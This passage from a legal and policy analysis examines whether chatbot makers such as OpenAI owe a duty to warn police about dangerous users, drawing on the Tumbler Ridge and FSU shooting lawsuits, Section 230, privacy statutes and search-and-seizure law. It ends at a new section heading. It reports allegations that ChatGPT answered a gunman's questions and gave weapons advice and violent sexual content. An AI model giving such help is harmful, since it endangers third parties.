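The argument in OpenAI's September motion in one of the FSU cases, which Law360 summarises, has a stronger legal basis in Florida than in California. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists, partly because it thought predictions of violence were too uncertain. A federal judge applying Florida law would need a strong reason to impose a duty on a chatbot company that a Florida court had declined to impose on a doctor. But Florida also recognises a duty when a defendant's own conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk"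 for other people. The plaintiffs are more likely to succeed by arguing that ChatGPT's answers created such a zone than by arguing that OpenAI should have behaved like a therapist.

### What OpenAI could foresee

Martin reports that when Joshi sued, she said OpenAI "knew this would happen" because there had been earlier cases and another was bound to follow. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what this gunman planned. Both statements could be true. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and, after the Las Vegas bombing, an example of an attacker using ChatGPT, so it could foresee that somebody would use it before a mass shooting. That doesn't mean it could foresee that Ikner would.

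General foresight may be enough for a claim about design. A carmaker cannot know which drivers will crash, but it knows that some will and has to design the car accordingly. A claim that OpenAI should have called the police requires foresight about a particular person, because the police cannot act on knowing only that one user in several hundred million is dangerous. So OpenAI's argument is much stronger against the complaint that it didn't report Ikner than against the complaint that ChatGPT answered him badly.

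In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI can argue that its reviewers saw nothing imminent and that eight months passed before the attack, but it cannot claim that it never looked at the user. The judge will not settle this on a motion to dismiss, because at that stage courts assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the plaintiffs survive the motion, they can question employees under oath and obtain the company's internal messages about the June decision, which may hurt OpenAI more than the damages would.

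### Would the call or the refusal have mattered?

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) also reports British Columbia's claim that a single telephone call could have prevented the tragedy. This is an argument about causation, and at trial the province and the families would have to show that a call would probably have prevented the attack, not just that it could have. They would have to persuade a jury that the RCMP would have taken the report seriously, that officers would have done something such as removing guns or arranging treatment, and that the effect would have lasted until February. Suppose, using invented figures, that each step had a 70% chance of happening if the steps before it had happened. The chance of all three would be about 34%, which is less than the plaintiffs need, so a claim can fail even when every step in it seems likely.

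The plaintiffs could argue for a shorter chain of causation. If officers had removed every gun from the home and kept them out, it might not matter whether treatment worked. The plaintiffs can also point to the second account, since a report in June might have led OpenAI or the police to look for it. In some American states, a patient who loses a chance of recovery through a doctor's negligence can collect part of the damages even if that chance was below 50%, but California's courts have not generally accepted this theory.

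The FSU plaintiffs face a different problem, which is proving causation. Joshi's suit, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm". This standard phrase for causation allows for several causes, so Joshi need not show that ChatGPT was the main one. But she would usually have to show that her husband would probably have lived if the chatbot had refused to answer. OpenAI says that the answers were freely available elsewhere. If a jury believes that Ikner would have looked them up and gone ahead, the claim fails even if ChatGPT should never have answered.

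OpenAI can argue in both sets of cases that the killer's own decision broke the chain of causation. Courts tend to reject this argument when the crime was the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a warehouse that leaves its doors open can't avoid liability for stolen goods by blaming the thief. So if the courts find that OpenAI had a duty to warn, this defence will probably fail.

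### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from someone else. It does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating that information. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that they came from someone else, though it could argue that the user's prompts and other people's training data supplied the substance. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* says that Section 230 may not cover such answers, that courts have not decided the question, and that the civil litigation over the FSU shooting will probably reach it before any criminal case does.

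A claim that OpenAI should have told the police is more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because the user wrote the dangerous messages. But in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a failure-to-warn claim against the company behind a networking site for models. The company allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find women to rape and did not warn its members. The court reasoned that a warning would not have required the company to remove or change anything users had posted. The same is true of a call to the RCMP. OpenAI could reply that Internet Brands had learned about the two men from an outside source, whereas OpenAI's only information came from the user's messages.

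*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), decided by the same appeals court, is less helpful to plaintiffs. In that case, a man died after buying contaminated heroin from a dealer he had met on a social website. The court held that the site owed him no duty of care because it had only provided neutral tools for people to talk to each other. The ruling supports OpenAI if Corley sees ChatGPT as a service that happened to carry dangerous messages, but not if she sees it as the other party to the conversation.

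In its November motion, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects "conversations with AI chatbots" just as it protects books and video games. It has some good precedents. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that violent video games are protected speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms could not sue its publisher on the ground that the book's contents were a defective product. But the judges in *Weirum* quickly rejected the radio station's First Amendment defence, and in 1997 another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

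Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot answers one person and can respond to what that person has just revealed. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered this difference in 2025 in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. Conway's order, which Garcia (2025) cited in testimony to a US Senate committee, granted part of the company's motion to dismiss and denied the rest. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product-liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and judges in other cases are free to disagree with it.

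OpenAI's two possible defences, the First Amendment and Section 230, also conflict. Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, so it does not cover ChatGPT's answers if they are OpenAI's own protected speech. The company can partly avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information instead of its own right to speak.

Neither defence helps OpenAI much against the allegation that its staff should have called the police. A duty to report threats to the police would not restrict what ChatGPT says. At most, OpenAI could argue that the duty would force the company itself to speak, or that users would write less freely if they feared being reported. The main obstacle to claims that OpenAI failed to warn is therefore the lack of a special relationship, while the First Amendment mainly affects claims about ChatGPT's answers.

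| Obstacle | Claim that OpenAI should have called the police | Claim that ChatGPT's answers were defective |
|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | Usually needed | Not needed |
| What the company must have foreseen | That this user was dangerous | That some users would be |
| Section 230 | Unclear, since the user wrote the warning signs | Probably weak, since ChatGPT wrote the answers |
| First Amendment | Minor | Serious |
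| Causation | Would the police have stopped the attack? | Would a refusal have stopped it? |

The stronger claim therefore differs between the two shootings. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have unusually good evidence of what the company knew, which matters most to the first claim. The FSU plaintiffs have little such evidence, but prosecutors and journalists have thousands of ChatGPT's answers.

### California or British Columbia

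Before OpenAI argued about whether it had a duty to warn, it argued that the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in British Columbia. It filed dozens of motions saying so in September, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It said the cases involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools, that the witnesses and records are there, and that these factors outweigh California's "generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state". The individual plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California.

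Each side is right about part of the evidence. The court will need witnesses from British Columbia to establish what the RCMP would have done with a report, and witnesses from San Francisco to explain why OpenAI didn't make one. OpenAI's appeal to the province's interests would be more persuasive if the province itself had not chosen to sue in California.

The families have a large financial stake in the answer. They argue that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs. The province's Family Compensation Act covers the money and services that relatives have lost, but not grief or the loss of a child's company. A 12-year-old earns no wage and supports nobody, so her parents would receive very little under the Act. California allows families to claim for lost love and companionship. Injured survivors can claim for pain and suffering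 in Canada, but in 1978 its Supreme Court capped such awards at $100,000, which is now more than $400,000 after inflation. Punitive damages also tend to be far larger in the United States.

This argument may carry less legal weight than one would expect. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a case about Scottish victims of an air crash, the US Supreme Court held that less generous foreign law is not normally a reason to keep a case in America. It made an exception for a remedy so inadequate that it amounts to none. The parents of a dead child could argue that an award of funeral costs comes close to no remedy, but a badly injured survivor could not make that argument. The Court also gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American's.

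Even if the families win this point, they might not get Californian damages, because a judge in San Francisco can apply British Columbia's law to some issues. OpenAI would still face the question of whether it had a duty if the families lost. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court also started from the rule that people need not protect strangers, but its list of possible exceptions included businesses that take on responsibilities to the public. A Canadian judge might find that list easier to apply to OpenAI than the law on psychotherapists.

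### What judges have decided so far

By early December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn the police about a user. Corley had not decided where the Tumbler Ridge cases should be heard or whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. Her one important ruling, on unsealing the chat logs, did not decide liability. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs intend to file amended complaints on 8 December that quote extensively from the logs. An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so OpenAI may have to file its motion again, and a decision on duty could come later than the November filings suggested.

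The FSU motion was also undecided, as far as is publicly known. In April 2026, a judge ruled against OpenAI in another case about violence against a third person, but only on procedure, without finding OpenAI responsible for its users' violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. OpenAI asked to halt his estate's federal suit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, writing that there was "doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* likewise describes a ruling about overlapping cases.

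### What a ruling would mean for other companies

Lawyers for every chatbot company would read a decision by Corley, though it would not bind other judges. The possible outcomes differ most in how they would treat companies that don't examine users' conversations.

| Possible ruling | Company whose staff read flagged chats | Company whose staff do not |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to warn | Keeps its own referral threshold | No change |
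| Duty once staff find a threat credible | Must act on such findings or risk damages | Escapes the duty |
| Duty if the company should have known | Must show that its reviews were careful | Must start looking, or justify not doing so |
| Liability only for harmful answers | Has reason to make its chatbot refuse more | Same |
| Cases move to British Columbia | No American answer yet | Same |

The second outcome best fits the allegations about June 2025, and it would most clearly reward companies for not monitoring their users. OpenAI faces 41 suits over Tumbler Ridge partly because its software flagged Van Rootselaar and its employees were concerned enough to argue about her. A competitor with no such software or employees could truthfully say it knew nothing. OpenAI already says something similar about Ikner. If that defence succeeds in Florida while OpenAI loses in California, a cautious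 lawyer might advise a new chatbot company not to hire reviewers, or to have them keep fewer notes.

In 1991 a US court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not examined. Four years later another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Together, the rulings made moderating legally riskier than not moderating. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to reverse the Prodigy decision. A rule that punished only the AI companies that read flagged conversations would similarly discourage companies from reading them, and Section 230 might not solve the problem this time.

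The third outcome would remove that reward, because not having looked would no longer be a defence. But judges and juries would have to decide, case by case, how much of everyone's private conversation a reasonable company reads. They would always decide this after a killing, with the killer's messages in front of them, and would seldom hear from users whom the police had visited needlessly. Companies would probably respond by searching and reporting more.

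Liability for harmful answers gives companies a different reason to review conversations. A company that never reviews them is still responsible for what its chatbot says, and would find it harder to discover and fix the faults. If courts recognised both kinds of claim, a company deciding whether to stop reviewing conversations would have to weigh the failure-to-warn lawsuits it might avoid against the lawsuits over harmful answers it might attract. The decision would probably depend on how large the awards were.

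Therapists' experience gives some reason for caution about a broad duty to warn. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates in American states before and after they adopted rules like Tarasoff's, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This could happen if patients hide violent thoughts or therapists avoid dangerous patients, much as Justice Clark had feared. The estimate seems surprisingly large, since few killers are in therapy at the time, and other changes in those states may explain part of it. Chatbot companies also can't easily avoid dangerous customers they haven't yet identified. But the study still suggests that a duty to warn can change what people say, as well as how their listeners respond.

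Courts would have trouble designing a duty that avoids these effects. A judge can decide whether OpenAI should have called the police about Van Rootselaar, but is poorly placed to set a referral threshold for the whole industry or to protect companies that report in good faith. California's legislature gave therapists a clear limit on liability and a clear way to discharge their duty, but not until nine years after Tarasoff.

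## What privacy law permits, and what changes when reporting is compelled

Privacy law mostly permits the warnings that a duty to warn would require. American and Canadian law both let a company tell the police about a user it believes is about to kill someone, so OpenAI could have reported Van Rootselaar in June 2025 if it had believed that. The law is less clear about a user who seems dangerous but not about to act, and it changes considerably once the state orders companies to look for dangerous users.

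### The emergency exception in American law

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when people were beginning to leave their email on other companies' computers. The Act bars companies that offer communications or storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing what their customers write, but it does not stop them from reading messages on their own servers. So if the Act covers ChatGPT, it restricts OpenAI only in sharing conversations with others.

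Under an exception in *Section 2702* of the U.S. Code, a provider may give messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that somebody could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. Good faith is a generous standard because it requires only that the company honestly believed there was an emergency, so a company that made an honest mistake would run little legal risk under this Act.

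The exception was narrower in 2001, when the provider's belief had to be reasonable and the danger "immediate". Congress dropped both conditions the following year. But the emergency must still be one that can't wait, which is hard to say of an attack that might be months away. OpenAI's old referral threshold required an imminent threat, which was close to this test, and a cautious lawyer would have had reason to keep it there. The company now refers some users who haven't mentioned a time, so it may have to argue that a person who wants to kill and could do so any day is already an emergency. That seems a fair reading, but a judge could disagree.

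A company may give the authorities only "communications relating to the emergency." If someone at OpenAI had noticed Ikner's questions on the last morning, the company could have sent those to the police, probably with earlier messages that helped explain them, but not a year of unrelated chats about things like haircuts and homework.

Read literally, the exception does not cover reports to foreign police, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. On that reading, OpenAI could have sent Van Rootselaar's messages to the FBI but not directly to the Canadian police, the RCMP. It could have given the RCMP her name, because the Act restricts account details less than messages, but not the substance of what she had written. This may be one reason OpenAI reported the Brazilian suspect through the FBI, and it could complicate the direct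 contacts that O'Leary promised Canadian ministers.

Two other exceptions might fill the gap. A provider may give a law enforcement agency messages that it "inadvertently obtained" and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that builds software to find violent conversations can hardly claim to have found them inadvertently. A provider may also disclose messages with the user's consent, and OpenAI could argue that all its users have given it. In an unrelated privacy suit, it argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A court might hesitate to treat accepting the terms of use as consent to a police report, because the Act would then protect almost no one.

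Users can sue a provider that breaks the disclosure rules, according to a Stanford course on US law, but the provider has a defence if it relied in good faith on something like a warrant. The minimum award is $1,000, which is trivial for one mistaken referral but could add up for a company that routinely reported thousands of people who posed no emergency.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress had two kinds of service in mind in 1986. One lets people send and receive electronic messages, and the other stores or processes data for the public. ChatGPT does some of each, but Congress did not design the categories for a program that writes its own replies to users.

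Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act clearly applies. For more than twenty years, she writes, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into online forms as the contents of communications. On that view, prompts and the chatbot's replies are contents too.

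Pfefferkorn finds some support in the government's conduct. A Homeland Security Investigations agent cited the Stored Communications Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. She admits that the agent may have reused the wording of an email warrant. The application suggests that the federal government expects to need a warrant for chats, but it is weak evidence of what the law means.

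Other lawyers are more cautious. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act "likely" prevents people in civil lawsuits from getting chats by subpoenaing OpenAI. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a 2026 conference panel on what protections the Act and the Constitution give chat logs.

There are two good arguments on the other side. First, the Act protects data held by a storage or processing service only if the provider may not use the contents for other purposes. OpenAI checks chats for rule violations and, depending on the user's settings, trains models on them. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use their customers' content for their own purposes, though the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision.

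Second, the Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. An email company only carries messages between other people, but OpenAI is arguably the recipient of what a user writes to ChatGPT. The website cases that support Pfefferkorn's argument that chats are communications could hurt her here. In 2001, a federal judge in New York treated websites as parties to their visitors' messages and allowed the sites to consent to an advertising firm collecting those messages. If OpenAI is a party to every chat, it can consent on its own to a police report, even when there is no emergency.

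If the Act were found not to apply, companies could report users more easily, but the Act's rules on what police can demand would no longer protect those users. The companies' own policies would then matter more. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI says it gives American police the contents of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas. Users might still have constitutional protection. The lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* undercuts the claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system, although the decision never mentions AI.

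### Judge Corley's ruling of 3 December

The question came before Corley because OpenAI wanted to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed. The logs contain thousands of messages, according to McIntyre. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation, but the judge rejected all three arguments.

Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, not that the Act doesn't apply. OpenAI had the burden of giving specific and compelling reasons for secrecy, and a company that argued more fully that the Act applies could still win on that point in another case. For now, the first prominent ruling on the subject gives chatbot makers little reason to think the Act prevents them from reporting a user.

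On the other two arguments, The Canadian Press reports that Judge Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for the logs to remain sealed and that the province opposed sealing them. She called OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague" and wrote that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. She found a blanket order "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

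Corley agreed to the plaintiffs' request to withhold advice on making explosives and other weapons, and both sides have 14 days to propose how to file those passages under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies are part of the cases. The rest of the logs were still sealed on 5 December, three days before the release date.

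### The exceptions in Canadian law

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). British Columbia has its own Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). Both start from consent. Michael Harvey, the province's privacy commissioner, says in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026) that PIPA rests on the premise that people must agree before an organisation collects, uses or discloses their information. He thinks online consent has become nearly meaningless.

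Regulators apply both laws to OpenAI. In May 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia began investigating the company jointly, each under its own statute. All four found violations, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. That case concerned the personal data used for early versions of ChatGPT, not reports to police.

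Each law has exceptions that a company could use to report a dangerous user without asking permission.

| Provision | When a company may disclose | To whom | Must it tell the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, section 2702(b)(8) | It believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A US government body | No |
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(d) | It has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a breach of the law that has happened, is happening or is about to happen | A government institution | No |
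| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | Anyone who needs the information | Yes, in writing and without delay |
| PIPA, section 18(1)(k) | It has reasonable grounds to believe that compelling circumstances affect someone's health or safety | Not specified | Yes, by mail |

The duty to tell the user makes two of these provisions unattractive. Few companies would want to tell a suspected attacker in writing that they had just called the police, and doing so might make an attack more likely. PIPEDA's section 7(3)(d) does not require this notice and suits a referral well, since it applies to disclosures a company makes on its own initiative. PIPA also allows disclosure to help police investigate an offence, but its wording concerns offences that have taken place, so a plan may not qualify unless describing or preparing it is already a crime.

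If OpenAI had agreed with its alarmed employees in June 2025, it could probably have relied on section 7(3)(d), because an intended attack is a breach of the law that is "about to be committed", at least if it is reasonably near. The eight-month gap before the attack raises the same doubt as under the American exception. A Canadian regulator seems very unlikely to punish a company for a careful report about a threatened mass shooting, but the outcome is less certain for a report based on an ambiguous fantasy.

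The advisory guidelines in Bill C-34, which Parliament is considering, would set the threshold for notifying the RCMP at reasonable grounds to *suspect* a risk. PIPEDA's main exception requires reasonable grounds to *believe*, so a company could follow the guidelines and not be covered by any exception. A reporting mandate would solve this problem because PIPEDA also permits any disclosure that the law requires. Parliament could also solve it without a mandate by adding an exception for reports that follow the guidelines.

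### Privacy as a reason to withhold records

Since the attack, OpenAI has resisted three attempts to obtain or publish records about Van Rootselaar. It opposed the release of the logs. It also refused to give them to the provincial government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Attorney General Niki Sharma told reporters that "we should all be asking them why".

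OpenAI had defensible reasons to refuse. The emergency was over by then, and Sharma was preparing to sue. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, the company had no clear right to give private messages to a government lawyer who merely asked for them. Even if the Act doesn't apply, users would have good reason to worry about a company that gave up chats to any official with a good cause. Refusing also suited OpenAI because the messages might help prove the province's case, and nobody outside the company can say which consideration mattered more.

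The third dispute is with Harvey's office. According to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about its products' interactions with Van Rootselaar, and the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the commissioner's list of announcements, lists the news of the challenge under 27 October.

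Noovo Info reports that the investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate given that the replies might influence someone's behaviour. The decision not to call the police is not its main focus. It is therefore closer to Florida's complaint about the chatbot's answers than to British Columbia's own lawsuit, but the records could still show how the company handled the account.

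News coverage of the challenge does not give OpenAI's grounds. It may be disputing the commissioner's authority over a company in California. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Scassa observes that large American firms, including OpenAI, often challenge the jurisdiction of Canadian privacy commissioners, as Clearview AI and Facebook did.

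Whatever the grounds, OpenAI's two positions are hard to reconcile. In San Francisco it cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the logs secret, while in British Columbia it was fighting an order from the official who enforces that law. That official can examine private messages without publishing them, so giving him the records would have intruded on the privacy of the shooter and her relatives much less than a public release. OpenAI's concern for privacy would be more believable if it had opposed only the public release.

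### When a company searches for the state

So far the law has mostly concerned what companies may do, but requiring them to act raises a constitutional question. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. If a landlord goes through a tenant's desk out of curiosity, finds plans for a bombing and takes them to the police, prosecutors can use them, even though the landlord may have been trespassing. If the police sent him, the search counts as the government's, and they would normally have needed a warrant.

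To tell these situations apart, courts consider whether the government knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the private person was pursuing aims of their own. OpenAI has its own reasons to scan chats, since it wants to enforce its rules, avoid lawsuits and avoid bad publicity after a killing. A legal requirement to scan could outweigh those reasons, and this worried Yahoo's Sean Zadig in the article reprinted by The Star.

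Under *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a search by a private company can count as a government search even when the law doesn't require it. Federal rules required railway companies to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had removed legal barriers to them, made plain that it wanted them and claimed a right to see the results. The same reasoning could apply to guidelines that merely urged chatbot companies to scan conversations, if the government pressed hard enough.

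The Court nonetheless upheld the railways' tests, finding them reasonable without warrants because their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to convict drivers. A legislature could make a similar argument about preventing massacres, but *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) makes that argument harder. In that case, a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital said it aimed to get the women into treatment, but the Court held that the tests were unreasonable without the patients' consent because their immediate purpose was to gather evidence for the police. A law that made companies search chats to report users to the police would look a lot like Charleston's policy. A law that sent the results to clinicians or threat assessors might have a better chance, provided that those recipients did not routinely pass the results to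 the police.

### What courts have said about child abuse material

American courts have considered these questions for years in cases about images of child abuse. The federal law on such images, which some advocates want to copy, requires providers to report what they know about but not to search for it. The lack of a duty to search matters constitutionally. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a man argued that AOL had acted as a government agent when it scanned his email. The appeals court disagreed because AOL had chosen to scan, and the duty to report what it found did not turn the scanning into a government search.

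*United States v. Rosenow* (2022) extended this to work more like that of OpenAI's investigations team. Yahoo's staff spent months examining accounts linked to child sexual exploitation in the Philippines and shared their findings with federal agents. The appeals court that covers California still considered the searches private, because Yahoo had its own business reasons for ridding its service of the material. Zadig's fear is therefore well founded if a law requires companies to search, but overstated if it only requires them to report what they have already found.

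The next problem is what the recipient of a report may do with it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software compared an email's four image attachments with its records of known abuse images and found one match. AOL closed the account and forwarded the unopened email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the non-profit that receives such reports. An analyst there opened the email and looked at all four pictures.

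Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote the decision. He held that the Center was a governmental entity, despite being a private corporation, because federal law gave it duties and powers that ordinary citizens lack. He also held that it had acted as the government's agent even if it was not a governmental entity. The Center had searched further than AOL by opening the email, since AOL knew only that one attachment matched. The appeals court upheld Ackerman's conviction in a second appeal in 2020 because the analyst had relied in good faith on the law as it then appeared.

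Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open attachments that software has matched but no employee has viewed. The court in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open them without a warrant, reasoning that a match made the files' contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the court covering California required a warrant because an investigator who looked at the images learned more than Google had known when it reported them.

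### How those rulings would apply to violent chats

A flag on a conversation is much less certain than a match with a known image, so even under the reasoning in *Miller*, police would have little basis for opening a flagged chat that no employee had read. This is a problem for Van Dort's proposed tipline, which could receive flagged content before anyone at the company had reviewed it. Congress would have to give the tipline duties and powers much like the Center's, so under *Ackerman* its experts might need a warrant to read the messages they were supposed to assess.

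Human review reduces the problem, because once OpenAI's employees have read a conversation, police can usually read the same messages without searching any further than the company did. They would need a warrant for the user's other chats. Human review would therefore make the evidence less open to legal challenge, as well as protecting harmless people from mistaken reports.

Police may also act without a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone is in imminent danger. A report of a shooting planned for that afternoon would therefore raise few constitutional difficulties, however the company had learned of the plan. Vaguer reports about people who might be dangerous one day would raise more, and a law that required reporting at a low threshold would produce mostly vague reports.

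The usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude the evidence from trial. That can destroy a child abuse prosecution in which the crime is possessing or sharing the excluded image. Exclusion matters less when the main aim is to prevent a massacre, because police can stop a shooting even if a court later excludes the report that alerted them. But prosecutors might then be unable to convict the person, and users could ask a court to block the reporting law altogether.

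A duty that covered only known threats would face a separate objection, because making a company hand over private messages could count as a search. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report certain large transactions, noting that the banks were parties to them. OpenAI is arguably a party to its users' chats in the same way. But the Court has since become more protective of records that companies hold. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required a warrant for a week of a phone's location history, even though the phone company had collected it in the ordinary course of business. A person's conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more than a week of location history.

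If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, Congress would also have to add an exception to it before requiring companies to report threats that fall short of an emergency. When Congress made providers report child abuse material, it added an exception for those reports to section 2702. States can't add exceptions to a federal statute, so a state law that required reports of non-emergency threats might conflict with the Act. Corley's ruling makes that conflict less likely but doesn't rule it out.

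### The Canadian Charter

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. Like the Fourth Amendment, it applies to the state and to anyone acting as its agent, so a Canadian law that ordered companies to search chats would be open to a similar challenge.

Canadian courts are less willing than American ones to let police build on a private search. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the computer to the police. The Supreme Court held that the board had been entitled to look but that the police still needed a warrant, because the teacher kept some expectation of privacy and the board could not waive it for him. It admitted the evidence anyway. A few messages in an urgent referral are a much smaller intrusion than an entire laptop,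 and Canadian police can also act without a warrant in an emergency. But the RCMP might not be entitled to read a conversation just because OpenAI's staff had read it.

PIPEDA's exceptions do not settle the matter either. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police asked an internet provider for the name behind an IP address without a warrant, relying on the exception for law enforcement requests. The Supreme Court held that the exception gave police no new search powers. Police are in a stronger position when a company reports a user voluntarily, because they did not ask for the information. That advantage would shrink if a statute required the report, because the state would then be asking for the messages in advance.

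Canada has required internet services to report child abuse material since 2011, but, like the American law, its statute expressly does not require them to search for it. C-34 contains a similar provision, but a court might have to decide whether the bill's duty to interrupt users who express an intention to kill amounts to a state-ordered search. The government's best argument would be that the chatbot only changes its own reply. That argument would be weaker if regulations under the bill later required the company to send the same conversation to the police.

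## What happens after police are told

Once a company calls the police, the outcome depends on what officers find and what the law lets them do. Three referrals, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, can be followed fairly closely.

### A stalking case in Florida

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026, after his girlfriend of six months left him. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, writes that he soon went from discussing the break-up to threatening to kill her "by the end of this month". In May OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed about two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. The sheriff's office received them about six days before deputies arrested him on 29 May, according to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based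 on local reporting.

The police responded quickly, but the referral may have been slow. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026) dates the threat to March in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. If that is right, Zhou's deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff heard of him. OpenAI has not said when its software flagged the account, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the reviewers or the FBI caused any delay.

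The sheriff's office received only Zhou's side of the conversation. A deputy who read it said the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts", according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. The woman had kept the threats Zhou sent her from a series of disposable phone numbers, and she gave them to detectives, who matched them to details in the chats. She told investigators that she had not gone to the police because she hoped he would stop and still had feelings for him.

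Zhou spent two days in jail before posting a $100,000 bond, and Goldman Sachs fired him. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports from court records that he pleaded guilty on 13 August to written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means accepting the plea without entering a conviction, and gave him eight years' probation. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years. He may not own weapons or contact the woman, and he must attend a programme for abusers and have a mental health evaluation.

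Nobody can say whether the referral prevented a murder. Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer says he owned none. The referral was justified either way, because he was already committing a crime against a frightened woman who had not reported it. His case is a poor guide to mass shootings, because before a mass shooting there is usually no victim who already has evidence saved on her phone.

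### Fifty-four days in custody in Brazil

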